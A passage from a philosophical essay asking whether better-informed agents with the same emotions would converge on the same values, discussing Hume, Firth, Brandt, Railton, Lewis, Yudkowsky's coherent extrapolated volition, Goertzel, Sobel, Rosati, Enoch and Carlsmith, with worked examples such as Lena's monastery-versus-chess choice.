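Goertzel did not think anyone could reach an ethical principle by reason alone. Reason draws conclusions from premises, and at the most abstract level, ethics is about which premises to start with. You can justify a rule by a system and a system by a principle, but he thought you must eventually stop justifying and make a nonrational choice.

Goertzel considered two explanations of how people make that choice. Hume attributed it to human nature, while Buddhists attribute it to a higher self that recognizes its connection with the rest of the universe. Goertzel thought both were partly right and tried to combine them using the idea of an *attractor*, a pattern that a system tends to fall into from many different starting points, just as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom.

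Goertzel suggested that some of human nature is peculiar to the human brain, while some consists of attractors that turn up in many complex systems. Certain ethical principles may seem convincing because they are "universal attractors" of this kind. If so, an AI without human emotions might still come to share a few of our principles. His view is somewhere between Hume's and Geddes's.

Even if these principles are attractors, it doesn't follow that they are good. Parasitism is found in nearly every ecosystem, but that doesn't make it good. Goertzel himself denied that being an attractor makes a principle logically correct, though he thought that such a principle in a sense "follows from the universe".

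He also saw that universal attractors might contradict each other, but left open whether the more powerful one would win or the outcome would depend on chance or context. Two agents with the same emotions might then settle on different principles.

When Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) returned to what an advanced AI might want in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel said that some goals seemed to him stupid or out of harmony with the cosmos. He offered this as an intuition, and it is hard to think of evidence that would count for or against it.

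### Hume on reason and feeling

Hume had already given most of the four-step argument in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In his example, a man says that he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, because he doesn't hate it for the sake of anything else. Reason can tell him that exercise prevents sickness, but it can't give him the hatred of pain that makes him care about this.

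Hume thought that moral judgments end in a feeling, which nature has probably made "universal in the whole species". He also thought that people often need to reason a lot and compare facts before they can feel the right thing, which is why knowledge matters.

Some of Hume's examples show people's values changing as they learn. People naturally praise giving money to beggars, because it seems to relieve distress, but they think less of it when they see it encouraging idleness. The ancients admired men who assassinated tyrants. Later experience suggested that assassinations made the remaining rulers more suspicious and cruel, so people stopped treating Brutus as a model. Anyone who doubts Hume's facts about beggars should, by his own account, also doubt the judgment he based on them.

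In a dialogue at the end of the book, Hume compares nations with different moral customs to the Rhine and the Rhône. Both rivers rise in the same mountains and gravity pulls both downhill, but the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south because the ground slopes differently. Better knowledge wouldn't remove differences in circumstances, so two well-informed agents with the same emotions might approve of different rules about sharing food if one lived with plenty and the other in a famine. They would still agree about which rule suited which place.

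Hume also recognized that people feel more for those close to them, as Ana does for her son. He thought they correct for this in moral judgments by taking a point of view that other people could share, just as they allow for distance when they judge the size of a faraway house. Ana can admit from this point of view that Bea's son deserves the scholarship more, though she may still hope that her own son gets it.

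### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth turned this shared point of view into an imaginary person. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he proposed that to call an act right is roughly to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His ideal observer is:

- omniscient about non-ethical facts
- "omnipercipient", or able to imagine any actual or possible event as vividly as if it were happening
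- disinterested, with no stake in who wins or loses
- dispassionate, without attachments such as love for a particular friend or jealousy of a particular rival
- consistent
- otherwise a normal person

Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts because an observer who already knew what was right would only be reporting it, which would make the definition circular.

The first two traits improve the observer's beliefs, and consistency improves its reasoning. But an ordinary person would have to lose some emotions to become disinterested and dispassionate, and the puzzle holds emotions fixed. So neither Ana nor Bea could judge the scholarship as an ideal observer, however much she knew. If both became ideal observers, they might well agree, but only because they no longer felt a special love for their own sons.

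The last trait, normality, is vague, and Firth's theory relies heavily on it. Caligula could have the first five traits. He could know everything, imagine his victims' pain perfectly, and be impartial about whose pain it was. Firth can exclude him by saying that he isn't normal. But an observer from a species in which everyone enjoyed cruelty would be normal for that species, so we have to decide whose normality counts. Firth's theory can give one answer to every moral question only if normal people with the other traits would react alike, and the definition doesn't guarantee that they would.

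### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), another American philosopher, Richard Brandt, proposed a test of a person's desires that doesn't require impartiality. He imagined a process called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody rewards him, scolds him or tells him what he ought to want. Brandt called a desire rational if the person would still have it after this process.

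The repetition matters because a person can know something without it affecting what he wants. The father no longer believes in the devil, but he still feels ashamed of his left-handed daughter. Brandt would have him think about why he feels ashamed, and how harmless left-handedness is, every time she picks up a pencil. After enough repetitions, the shame might fade.

Brandt's process creates a difficulty for the fixed-emotions puzzle because it seems to change both knowledge and emotions. The father's shame might fade because he finally grasps a fact, which is consistent with the puzzle, or because repetition has weakened an old association, which changes his emotional structure. An agent that only stored the facts, without going through the process, might keep feelings that a better-informed person would have lost.

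Brandt's test also doesn't guarantee agreement, because two people could go through the therapy and come out with different desires, and both sets would be rational. If Caligula's cruelty survived the therapy, it would be rational by Brandt's definition.

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, considered a slightly different question in *Moral Realism* (1986). He described a traveler named Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while water or another clear fluid would help. Railton imagined a second Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton took this to show what is good for Lonnie.

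Railton asked what the informed self would want *for the ordinary self*, because the two may need different things. For example, a person who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia but might still advise his ignorant self to buy one.

An improved agent could likewise be glad it once had certain values without still having them. Suppose a girl practices the violin for years because she wants to be the best player in the world. As an adult who knows how good the best players are, she no longer has that ambition, but she is glad she had it at twelve. If she could advise her younger self, she would tell her to keep practicing. She endorses the old value for the girl she was but not for herself now, and *stability*, as defined earlier, doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of endorsement.

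Railton's approach also allows advice to differ from person to person. A traveler who was well hydrated and short of calcium might be right to drink the milk. Two informed advisers could agree on what each traveler should drink, which is a kind of convergence, even if the drinks differ. For morality, Railton asked what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally, rather than what one person's adviser would recommend. So he too had to add impartiality to get from a person's good to what is right.

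### Lewis and the meaning of "we"

The philosopher David Lewis made the need for shared emotions explicit. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't desires the drug but doesn't value it. This is close to the distinction between endorsing a value and merely being moved by it.

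Lewis's ideal conditions are the fullest possible *imaginative acquaintance* with the thing in question, which means imagining as fully as possible what it would be like if it were real. Someone deciding whether to value a life of fame would picture the dull parties and the strangers at the gate as well as the applause.

It is uncertain how far this would take people toward agreement. Many people in the ancient world saw slavery every day and knew that they could be enslaved themselves if they lost a war, but they didn't conclude that slavery was wrong. A defender of the four-step argument could reply that they had false beliefs, for instance that some people were slaves by nature or that no society could manage without slaves. That may well be true, but a defender who explains every disagreement this way needs independent evidence of the false beliefs.

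The most important word in Lewis's definition may be "we". It can mean all of us only if everyone would value the same things under ideal conditions. Otherwise it has to mean the speaker and others like him, and two groups that seem to disagree about what is valuable may each be making a true claim about themselves. Lewis didn't claim to know how alike people are. On his theory, this is a question about human psychology, which philosophers can't settle by analyzing the word "value".

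An AI whose dispositions differ from ours could understand that we would value something under ideal conditions, but it would still need a reason to care about that.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), tries to give an AI such a reason. A superhuman AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on the parts where people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky later wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the AI would "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", and that the programmers would not impress their own values on it. Geddes also imagined superposing images, but he thought every mind already contained the same image underneath.

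The four-step argument uses only two of CEV's four conditions, more knowledge and faster thinking. This makes shared values harder to establish, because the other two conditions could bring people's values closer in ways that knowledge and speed can't.

The third condition, being more the people we wish we were, allows people's emotions to change. It would let Fred lose the hatred he doesn't want to have, and it might let Caligula lose his cruelty, if he wished to. Yudkowsky calls what we are *human* and what we wish we were *humane*. He doesn't assume that this condition always produces agreement. It could settle some decisions, since someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. But someone unsure what kind of person to become might be unsure about hundreds of other decisions as a result.

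The fourth condition, having grown up farther together, gives people something of a shared history. Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to work out what you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because living among other people is part of what makes people nice. The extrapolation could also leave out influences people would rather not have, such as trashy television. In the fixed-emotions puzzle, two agents might never meet, so they may lack this shared history.

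Yudkowsky acknowledges that even one person's wishes could diverge widely. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Versions of Fred in different quantum histories would write different code, and probably different AIs, though they all began with the same emotions and beliefs. This makes it hard to see why Fred should be expected to agree with a stranger.

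For this reason, CEV doesn't assume that everyone would agree. It also allows that a person's improved wishes may be hard to act on because of their distance from the present person, their *spread* or their *muddle*. Spread means the wishes are unpredictable, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle means they conflict, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you had one but would complain if you didn't.

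Where people's wishes conflict, the AI would consider how many people hold each wish, how strongly they hold it, and how clear it is. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but suppose the majority's preference has a strength of 1 and the minority's a strength of 8. Multiplying each group's share by its strength gives 0.6 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, so the minority's opposition would be enough to stop the AI from acting.

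The AI would need the most agreement to steer humanity toward one narrow future, and less to prevent something. If a choice depended on decisions that humanity hadn't yet made, it would keep the options open and wait. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would leave the problem for a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that the project failed visibly and safely.

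With these precautions, CEV could still work if the four-step argument were only partly right. People would need to agree about some important things, such as not wanting to die in a war between machines, but CEV could leave other questions unsettled. If very few wishes cohered, though, the AI would have little to do.

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* argues that what is right shouldn't change when someone tampers with what people want. It responds to a summary of his view offered by the philosopher Toby Ord: "I should X" means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed. CEV might seem to define what is right in a similar way. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that follows the principle "Do what I want". If its programmer mildly wants something scarce, the AI can do better by making him strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then giving him many of them. The fixed-emotions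 puzzle avoids this problem by holding emotional structure constant. Yudkowsky's third condition can't do this, so it has to distinguish changes that people would welcome from changes merely imposed on them.

### Coherent aggregated volition

In 2010, Goertzel proposed an alternative, *coherent aggregated volition*, that leaves out most of the extrapolation. The AI would look for a compact and consistent set of values close to those people already have. Goertzel wanted to keep the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal while avoiding the difficulty of saying what people would want if they were very different. This also fits his 2005 objection, in which he refused to accept an end state as good just because a calculation about improved humans had produced it.

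The proposal is simpler than CEV, but it may allow less moral improvement. If most people hold a value because of a factual mistake, a method that stays close to their present values may preserve that value. In a society where nearly everyone thought slavery was natural, the method could have produced a compact, consistent defense of slavery. CEV at least takes into account what the slaveholders would think if they were better informed.

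Coherent aggregated volition doesn't depend on anyone's values converging, since it can find a compromise between people who would never agree. But the compromise may be one that nobody endorses. Suppose Ruth wants no fishing, and the Omar who is unmoved by suffering wants to fish every Sunday. Fishing on alternate Sundays is as close as possible to both their wishes, but neither would endorse it, because Ruth would still think the fishing cruel and Omar would think the Sundays without it were wasted.

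## The view that better-informed selves can disagree

The four-step argument begins by assuming that an agent's emotional structure and beliefs settle what it values on reflection. Several philosophers doubt this. If they are right, a person could learn everything there is to know in either of two ways and, with the same emotions, end up wanting different things depending on which way she learned it. These philosophers mostly wrote about full-information accounts of a person's good, such as Brandt's and Railton's, but their objections matter for convergence too, because we can hardly count on different agents to agree if fully informed versions of the same agent might not.

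### The same facts in different forms

Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that in Brandt's test, a person goes over all the facts that could affect his desires, drawn from the science of his day, other publicly available evidence and the principles of logic. Velleman objects that people can represent the same fact in many ways, some of which move them more than others.

Suppose Ines sits on a council voting on a dam that will bring electric light to 200,000 homes and flood a valley where 4,000 people live. She can picture a boy doing his homework under a new lamp, or an old man carrying his front door uphill to save it from the water. Both pictures are accurate. She might favor the dam after a morning thinking about the boy and oppose it after a morning thinking about the old man, without any change in her emotional structure or her beliefs about the dam. In the model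 J = f(E, B, R), B includes what she believes but not how she pictures it, so Velleman's objection applies even when emotions stay fixed.

Even if Ines pictured every home and every displaced person, she would have to decide how much attention to give each one. Giving each a minute would take 204,000 minutes, or about 142 days without sleep. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would finish in under three and a half hours, so thinking faster does help here. But giving everyone a minute is itself a decision about what matters. It gives a new lamp as much attention as a lost home, and it gives the people who gain from the dam 50 times as much attention in total as the people who lose. Ines could instead attend to each person in proportion to how much is at stake for them, but then she would have to know how to compare a lamp with a home, which is what she was trying to work out.

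She could also read a table of figures instead of looking at the pictures. But figures are another way of representing the facts, and most people would find them less moving than either picture.

### Lives that someone must live to know

Ines can at least picture a lamp without owning one. In Sobel (1994), *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, the philosopher whose doubts about Smith's convergence appeared earlier argued that whole lives are harder. A fully informed judge would have to know what each of a person's possible lives would be like for that person. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, explains that the judge can't just read reports, since some experiences may contain information that nobody can get any other way. She has to live the lives. Sobel considered two ways she might do it:

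- On the *serial* model, she lives them one after another and remembers them all.
- On the *amnesia* model, she forgets each life before she starts the next.

The problem with the serial model is that remembering earlier lives changes what later ones are like. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like as her first.

The order in which a person samples two lives can also determine which one she prefers. Lena is choosing between a contemplative life in a monastery and a competitive life on the professional chess tour, so she tries each for a year. She has always judged things by what she is used to. She judges the first life without comparing it to the other, but marks down the second for lacking what she learned to look for in the first. If either life would score 7 out of 10 when tried first, and the comparison takes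 2 points off the second, she will prefer whichever life she tried first.

| Order | Contemplative life | Competitive life | Lena prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery first | 7 | 5 | Contemplative |
| Chess tour first | 5 | 7 | Competitive |

If she lives in the monastery first, the tour strikes her as noisy and vain, but if she tours first, the monastery seems pointless because nobody there can win. Either way, she has spent a year in each life and would sincerely say that she knows what both are like.

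The order in which Lena tries the two lives matters here because their scores are close. If the contemplative life scored 8 when fresh and the competitive life scored 5, she would prefer the contemplative life by 8 to 3 if she started in the monastery and by 6 to 5 if she started on the tour. Her preference reverses only if the gap between the fresh scores is smaller than the 2 points that a life loses when she tries it second. So even if Sobel is right, better-informed versions of Lena could agree that both lives are better than prison.

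Lena's emotional structure is the same in both orders, since it includes her habit of judging by comparison. A real year in a monastery might also make her permanently calmer. That would change her emotional structure, which the puzzle holds fixed, but the effect of the comparison would remain even without that change.

A defender of full information could say neither Lena is fully informed. The one who started in the monastery doesn't know what the monastery is like after a year on the tour, so she should go back and find out. But she would go back as someone who had already spent a year in each place, and there would be further sequences she hadn't tried.

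The amnesia model avoids this problem because Lena experiences each life without remembering the other. But her two judgments may conflict. She may say in the monastery, having forgotten the tour, that nothing could tempt her to leave, and say on the tour, having forgotten the monastery, that nothing could tempt her to give up chess. If she recovers both sets of memories at the end, she has to compare the judgments in some frame of mind, and it isn't clear which frame of mind would be neutral.

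Gwern lists possible replies: some procedure might combine the judgments, or a fully informed agent might agree with itself at every stage. But nobody has specified the procedure, and the second reply assumes what Sobel denies.

Two graduate theses that Gwern discusses offer more modest replies. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing lives in pairs, with points to break ties. He thought the ranking should be accurate but needn't be perfectly precise, since people compare ice cream flavors well enough without precision. Anton Tupa thought a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. He doubted that knowing what something is like tells us anything important about its value. Lena would find that surprising, since she spent a year at chess tournaments when she could have just read about them. But Tupa is right that facts can settle some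 comparisons, since Lena doesn't need to experience prison to compare it with other lives.

Gwern replies that Sobel requires an ideal judge who never makes mistakes, and hardly any moral theory could survive that requirement. If we drop it, a judge who is usually right is enough. This is a good defense of full-information accounts as a guide to how well someone's life is going. One of Gwern's readers defended them differently, suggesting that if some well-informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable. Such cases don't give us a reason to reject the accounts, just as borderline cases don't give us a reason to reject the word "bald".

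Lena could accept all of this and still have two possible futures, one where she endorses winning at chess and one where she thinks it is a waste of time. The four-step argument requires a single answer, and an account of her good that allows borderline cases doesn't provide one.

### Experiences that change what we care about

The philosopher L. A. Paul found a similar difficulty in ordinary decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she distinguished experiences that teach you something you could learn no other way from experiences that change what you care about. Having a child can do both. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't accurately imagine what it will be like, and she also has to choose whether to judge it by her present preferences or by the ones she would have as a parent.

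Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single. Knowing his future preferences therefore doesn't help him choose.

An agent with fixed emotions could have only some of these experiences. It could taste a new fruit, since that needn't change what it is disposed to feel. But if knowing what parenthood is like requires acquiring a parent's emotions, an agent that lacks those emotions can't know it while its emotions stay fixed. So for some kinds of knowledge, it may be impossible to improve B while holding E fixed.

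### The adviser who could appreciate every life

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) argues that this problem makes the idea of a fully informed adviser incoherent. *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin, 1995) explains Rosati's argument by contrasting two kinds of choice. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change your tastes, but a man choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. He would normally need to be one sort of person to appreciate the first life and another to appreciate the second. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality, and so no standpoint from which to prefer either.

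Rosati also doubted that such an adviser would have any authority. For example, a man who freely tells his friends about their faults may have no empathy, but his adviser would need to feel it to know how uncomfortable he makes them. The adviser would want him to stop, but it isn't clear why he should care what the adviser wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants him to.

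Both objections rely on the adviser having emotional capacities that the ordinary person lacks, so they largely don't apply to the fixed-emotions puzzle. The tactless man's better-informed self would have no more empathy than he does. It would know that his friends wince and will soon stop inviting him to dinner, so it might advise him to keep quiet. He could easily accept this advice because it appeals to something he already wants. But the adviser would still lack something his friends could have told it about.

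Norlin was not convinced that Rosati had shown the adviser to be impossible rather than just very hard to imagine. He also pointed out that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about one's options, when it could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. This weaker definition suits an agent with fixed emotions, but agents with different capacities would then have to meet different standards.

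In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu disputes Rosati's point about authority. Rosati argued that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, so they can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among their motivations. If the tactless man wishes he were kinder, an empathetic adviser would be helping him get something he wants. If he has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply doesn't answer Rosati's objection.

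Railton's adviser, who considers what would suit the ordinary self, doesn't settle the matter either. An adviser who loved chocolate would presumably not recommend it to someone who hated it. But the tactless man may care as little about what an empathetic adviser wants for him as he does about his friends' feelings.

Loeb (1995) identified a similar tension in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. He argued that no single theory could satisfy both intuitions that make full-information theories appealing. One is that a person's good must be able to motivate her. The more we change someone to inform her, the less likely her conclusions are to motivate the person she was before.

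Loeb also raised a practical version of Sobel's worry, that learning enough would take many lifetimes. This would be less of an obstacle for a faster mind. We could instead require less information, as Brandt did when he limited it to the science of the person's day. But Loeb thought that a person's good would then depend implausibly on when she lived, so that a medieval patient's good, for example, would depend on medieval medicine.

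### Whether there is any reason to idealize

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why the desires of a fully informed self, if we could specify one, should count for more than the desires a person already has. He was asking *subjectivists*, who think that things are good for a person because she wants them in the right way. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

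Enoch compared idealization to putting a new battery in a watch. We replace the battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to replace the battery. A subjectivist thinks that a person's desires make things good for her, so the subjectivist seems to have no reason to idealize her desires either.

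Subjectivists can't easily give up idealization, because people often want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Enoch concludes that subjectivists must choose between a natural theory that gives absurd answers and a more plausible one that they can't justify. He allows that they might do better if they proposed to revise our ordinary idea of value rather than describe it.

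Sobel replied that the informed self can be right or wrong about what each option would be like. Someone who wants to find her favorite ice cream should rinse her mouth between flavors, taste them when she is equally hungry, and vary the order. These precautions give her a more accurate idea of each flavor without anyone having to know in advance which is really her favorite. Similarly, the woman who wants to marry desires a marriage that she falsely imagines. Sobel thinks that only desires formed with an accurate idea of an option are, in a sense, desires for the option itself. He takes the phrase "perfect forecast" from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who required the forecast to be emotional as well as intellectual.

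Enoch thought that only a person's actual desires could connect her to her good in a way that wouldn't feel alien. Sobel answered that people ask locals where to eat without feeling alienated from the dinners they end up enjoying. People can also feel alienated from desires they already have, as an addict often does.

Sobel seems to be right that subjectivists have a reason to want the forecast. But the ice cream test depends on precautions that Lena can't take. She can rinse her mouth between flavors, but nothing she could do between a year in the monastery and a year on the tour would leave her both fresh and informed. So Sobel has explained why Lena should want to know what both lives are like, but he hasn't explained which version of her would know it. He accepts that an idealization loses the justification he gives to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast, and he says that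 his 2009 article doesn't answer every serious objection to informed-desire accounts, including those he made in 1994.

### Choosing how to be improved

Knowing more is only one way to improve a person, and somebody has to decide which ways count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that this decision already expresses values.

Carlsmith starts with an imaginary robot called Clippy, which has "maximize paperclips!" written in a special slot in its program. We can make Clippy as clever and knowledgeable as we like without changing the slot. We don't need an improved Clippy to tell us what Clippy values, because we can read the slot. Carlsmith thinks humans have no such slot. Our beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization is meant to turn them into a coherent set of values. We can't require the process to preserve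 a person's "real" values if those values are defined as whatever it produces.

An emotional structure can also leave a choice open. Ines can be permanently disposed to feel for both the boy and the old man, though nothing in those dispositions determines how she votes.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, were more hopeful. They pointed to research suggesting that the brain has several systems for assigning value. One plans by representing outcomes, while a cruder one repeats whatever worked before. People's choices might be inconsistent because these systems compete, and the planning system might contain something like a hidden set of consistent preferences. If so, researchers might one day find a slot for values in humans like the one in Clippy. But Muehlhauser and Helm prefer the planning system because they think people would endorse it on reflection,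 so they too have to choose which part of a person to trust. They also list how to reach a unique set of final values as an unsolved problem.

Carlsmith illustrates how hard this choice can be with a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. If your fully informed self has read everything, it has read this novel and is an egoist. You may consider that brainwashing now, though you would consider it insight afterwards. The puzzle holds emotions fixed, so it excludes a novel that works by deadening sympathy. But the novel might instead leave your sympathy alone and persuade you to stop approving of it, and holding emotions fixed wouldn't prevent that.

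There are three places to look for the right procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with all of them:

- *Facts that don't depend on the person's attitudes.* Full information looks like a neutral standard. But if what you know now can't tell you which of two things to care about for its own sake, he thinks that knowing everything won't tell you either.
- *The person's actual attitudes.* She could choose the procedure she trusts most today. But she may be torn between several, and her choice might be a mistake that she would want to correct.
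- *The person's idealized attitudes.* She could use the procedure that she would choose if she were improved. This is circular, and it is also too easy to satisfy, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith also finds it hard to say when the improvement should stop. For example, ten copies of you might think for a thousand years while another ten check each step, but one could still ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or someone to check the second ten.

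Carlsmith considers the reply that many procedures might lead to roughly the same place. He thinks that even if they don't, they may agree about a lot. For example, few of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as they could, so it would be a mistake for him to do it now. Lena similarly agrees with herself about prison. Where better-informed selves still disagree, Carlsmith doesn't think there is a hidden answer to discover. The person has to choose which values to hold, and by choosing she partly makes herself into someone who holds them.

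### Whether the improved self has authority

If Lena became vastly more intelligent, she might look back on her old life with horror. According to Gwern, Sobel suggested in 1994 that an ideal self might despise its ordinary self and wish it dead. Gwern dismissed this as an obvious case of treating an ideal judge as human. That is a fair reply for many imaginary judges, but in the fixed-emotions puzzle the improved Lena is assumed to have human emotions.

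Lena already dreads dementia. After a thousand years of thinking faster than anyone alive, she might dread becoming her old self again in the same way, and she wouldn't need any new emotions to do so.

Railton's question helps here because it is about what the improved Lena would want for the Lena who is still living the old life, not whether she would want to go back to it herself. The Lena who is still there isn't losing anything, so the improved Lena's fear of loss is no reason to think the old life is bad. The improved Lena could be terrified of returning and still advise her old self to see more of her sister. But she might sincerely believe that the old life isn't worth living even for someone who has never known anything better, and then her answer to Railton's question would be just as grim.

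We have some reason to distrust that answer. Lena took 2 points off the monastery because she had been on the tour first, and a thousand years of brilliant thought might lead her to take off many more. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. A woman who expects to live another forty summers may treasure each one partly because there are so few. Her improved self could know this about her and still be unable to see why a single summer was so special.

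Carlsmith imagines a more extreme case, in which a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. It can't explain why, except that the result is a bit like happiness, and it admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious. It tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became that self, but he isn't sure that this gives him a reason to agree now. He asks if someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult the superintelligent being the dog could have become, and most people would hesitate to let that being decide.

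Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition behind this hesitation, which is that the standards by which we judge how well a person's life goes must not be completely alien to her own goals. Carlsmith goes further and lets a person reject even an ideal self that he can understand. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that what the friend would become is just another fact about him, and that he can decide how to respond to it.

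Lena has more reason to listen to her improved self than to the galaxy-sized brain, because her improved self is disposed to feel the same things she does. If the improved Lena says that the monastery will close next year, or that Lena's knees won't survive all that kneeling, Lena should listen, because the improved Lena knows more about such facts. If she says that Lena should give up chess because it is worthless, Lena should want to know how she reached that view, and in particular whether she went to the monastery first, since the order of her experiences may have shaped it.

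## Whether emotions and final values stay the same as an agent improves

In the story, the improved Lena thinks for a thousand years and keeps the emotional structure she started with. It isn't obvious what keeping it for that long would mean, or whether it is possible. Even if her emotions stayed the same, her final values might change.

### Three meanings of "the same emotions"

Nadia is afraid of her neighbor's dog. It barks whenever she walks past, and she thinks it would bite her if it could. Then she learns that it has no teeth. Her emotional structure could stay the same in any of three ways:

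- *The same range.* Nadia can still feel fear, along with every other emotion she could feel before. It doesn't matter what she feels them about.
- *The same rule.* Nadia still fears whatever she takes to be dangerous. She no longer thinks the dog is dangerous, so she stops fearing it.
- *The same feelings.* Nadia still fears the dog.

If "the same emotions" means only the same range of emotions, an agent could still feel them toward very different things. Caligula might be capable of every human emotion, including pity, but feel pity only for executioners. A man could go from loving his children to loving only his stamp collection without gaining or losing an emotion. We would therefore have no reason to expect an agent's values to be stable, or to expect two agents with the same range to agree.

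Requiring an agent to keep the same feelings holds too much fixed. The woman who stepped on a frog would still have to feel nothing after learning it was a frog, and Omar would have to enjoy fishing just as much after learning that trout feel pain. Such agents might well keep their old values, but only because nothing they learned could affect how they felt.

The definition used so far amounts to "same rule", the only one of the three that keeps an agent recognizably the same while letting knowledge affect it.

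### How knowledge changes feelings

Many psychologists think human emotions work roughly this way. According to *appraisal theories*, which Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus helped develop, a person first appraises a situation, often too quickly to notice, and her emotion depends on that appraisal. She judges whether the situation affects anything she cares about, whether it helps or harms, who is responsible, and whether she can do anything about it. If you find a dent in your car and think a neighbor kicked it, you will probably be angry. If you then remember backing into a post, you will probably be embarrassed.

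On these theories, a much better-informed agent could feel very differently while following the same rule. People usually fear threats they aren't sure they can handle, so an agent that could handle nearly anything would seldom be afraid. Hope requires uncertainty, so an agent that always knew how things would turn out would never hope. It would still have the dispositions to fear and hope, but it would hardly ever feel either. If it had once loved adventure because of the fear and the hope, it might no longer see the point of it.

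Appraisal theories also make "the same emotions" ambiguous, because whether an event pleases someone depends partly on what she already cares about. If we count everything she cares about as part of her emotional structure, then holding that structure fixed also fixes her final values, so they are stable only because we assumed they were. If we count none of it, her emotional structure could stay the same while her feelings about events changed completely. For example, a football fan who switches teams still feels joy when his team wins and gloom when it loses.

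The most useful approach is probably to hold only a few basic concerns fixed, such as disliking pain and being fond of one's family, and ask whether an improving agent would keep the more specific values that grew out of them.

Engineers face a similar choice when they design motivation for machines. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes a framework called MetaMo, in which an agent's state combines its goals with a set of modulators, which are roughly like moods. An appraisal step, Ψ, works out what a situation means for that state, and then a decision step, D, selects a response. Together they form the process F = D ∘ Ψ. An engineer could leave Ψ alone and change the goals, which would produce something like the football fan.

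Like the father who was still ashamed of his left-handed daughter, Nadia may have a feeling that her beliefs no longer support, and flinch when the dog barks. An appraisal theorist can say that her quick, automatic appraisal still treats the dog as dangerous. If so, learning more won't calm her down unless it changes that appraisal too, which is what Brandt's repeated reminders were for. (Studies of people with brain lesions, which come up later, concern cases where the rule itself may have changed.)

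### Thinking a thousand times faster

The "same rule" determines which emotion an agent feels but not how long it lasts. If the agent thinks faster, the emotion could speed up along with the agent's thoughts, or it could last as long as before in outside time. At 1,000 times human speed, an emotion that still lasted one hour of outside time would span 1,000 hours of thought, or about 42 days.

| For an ordinary person | If it keeps its outside duration | If it scales with thought |
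|---|---|---|
| Anger fades after 20 minutes | The agent is angry for 14 days of thought | The anger is over in 1.2 seconds |
| Boredom sets in after 30 minutes | The agent gets bored after 21 days of thought | The agent is bored in 1.8 seconds |
| Patience runs out after waiting a week for a reply | The agent waits for 19 years of thought | The agent gives up after 10 minutes |

Suppose Steve insults Fred, whose thinking has been sped up. If Fred's anger lasts as long by the clock as it did before, he has two weeks' worth of thinking in which to plan his revenge and find a way to justify it. If his anger fades faster in proportion to his thinking, he may calm down before Steve finishes the sentence.

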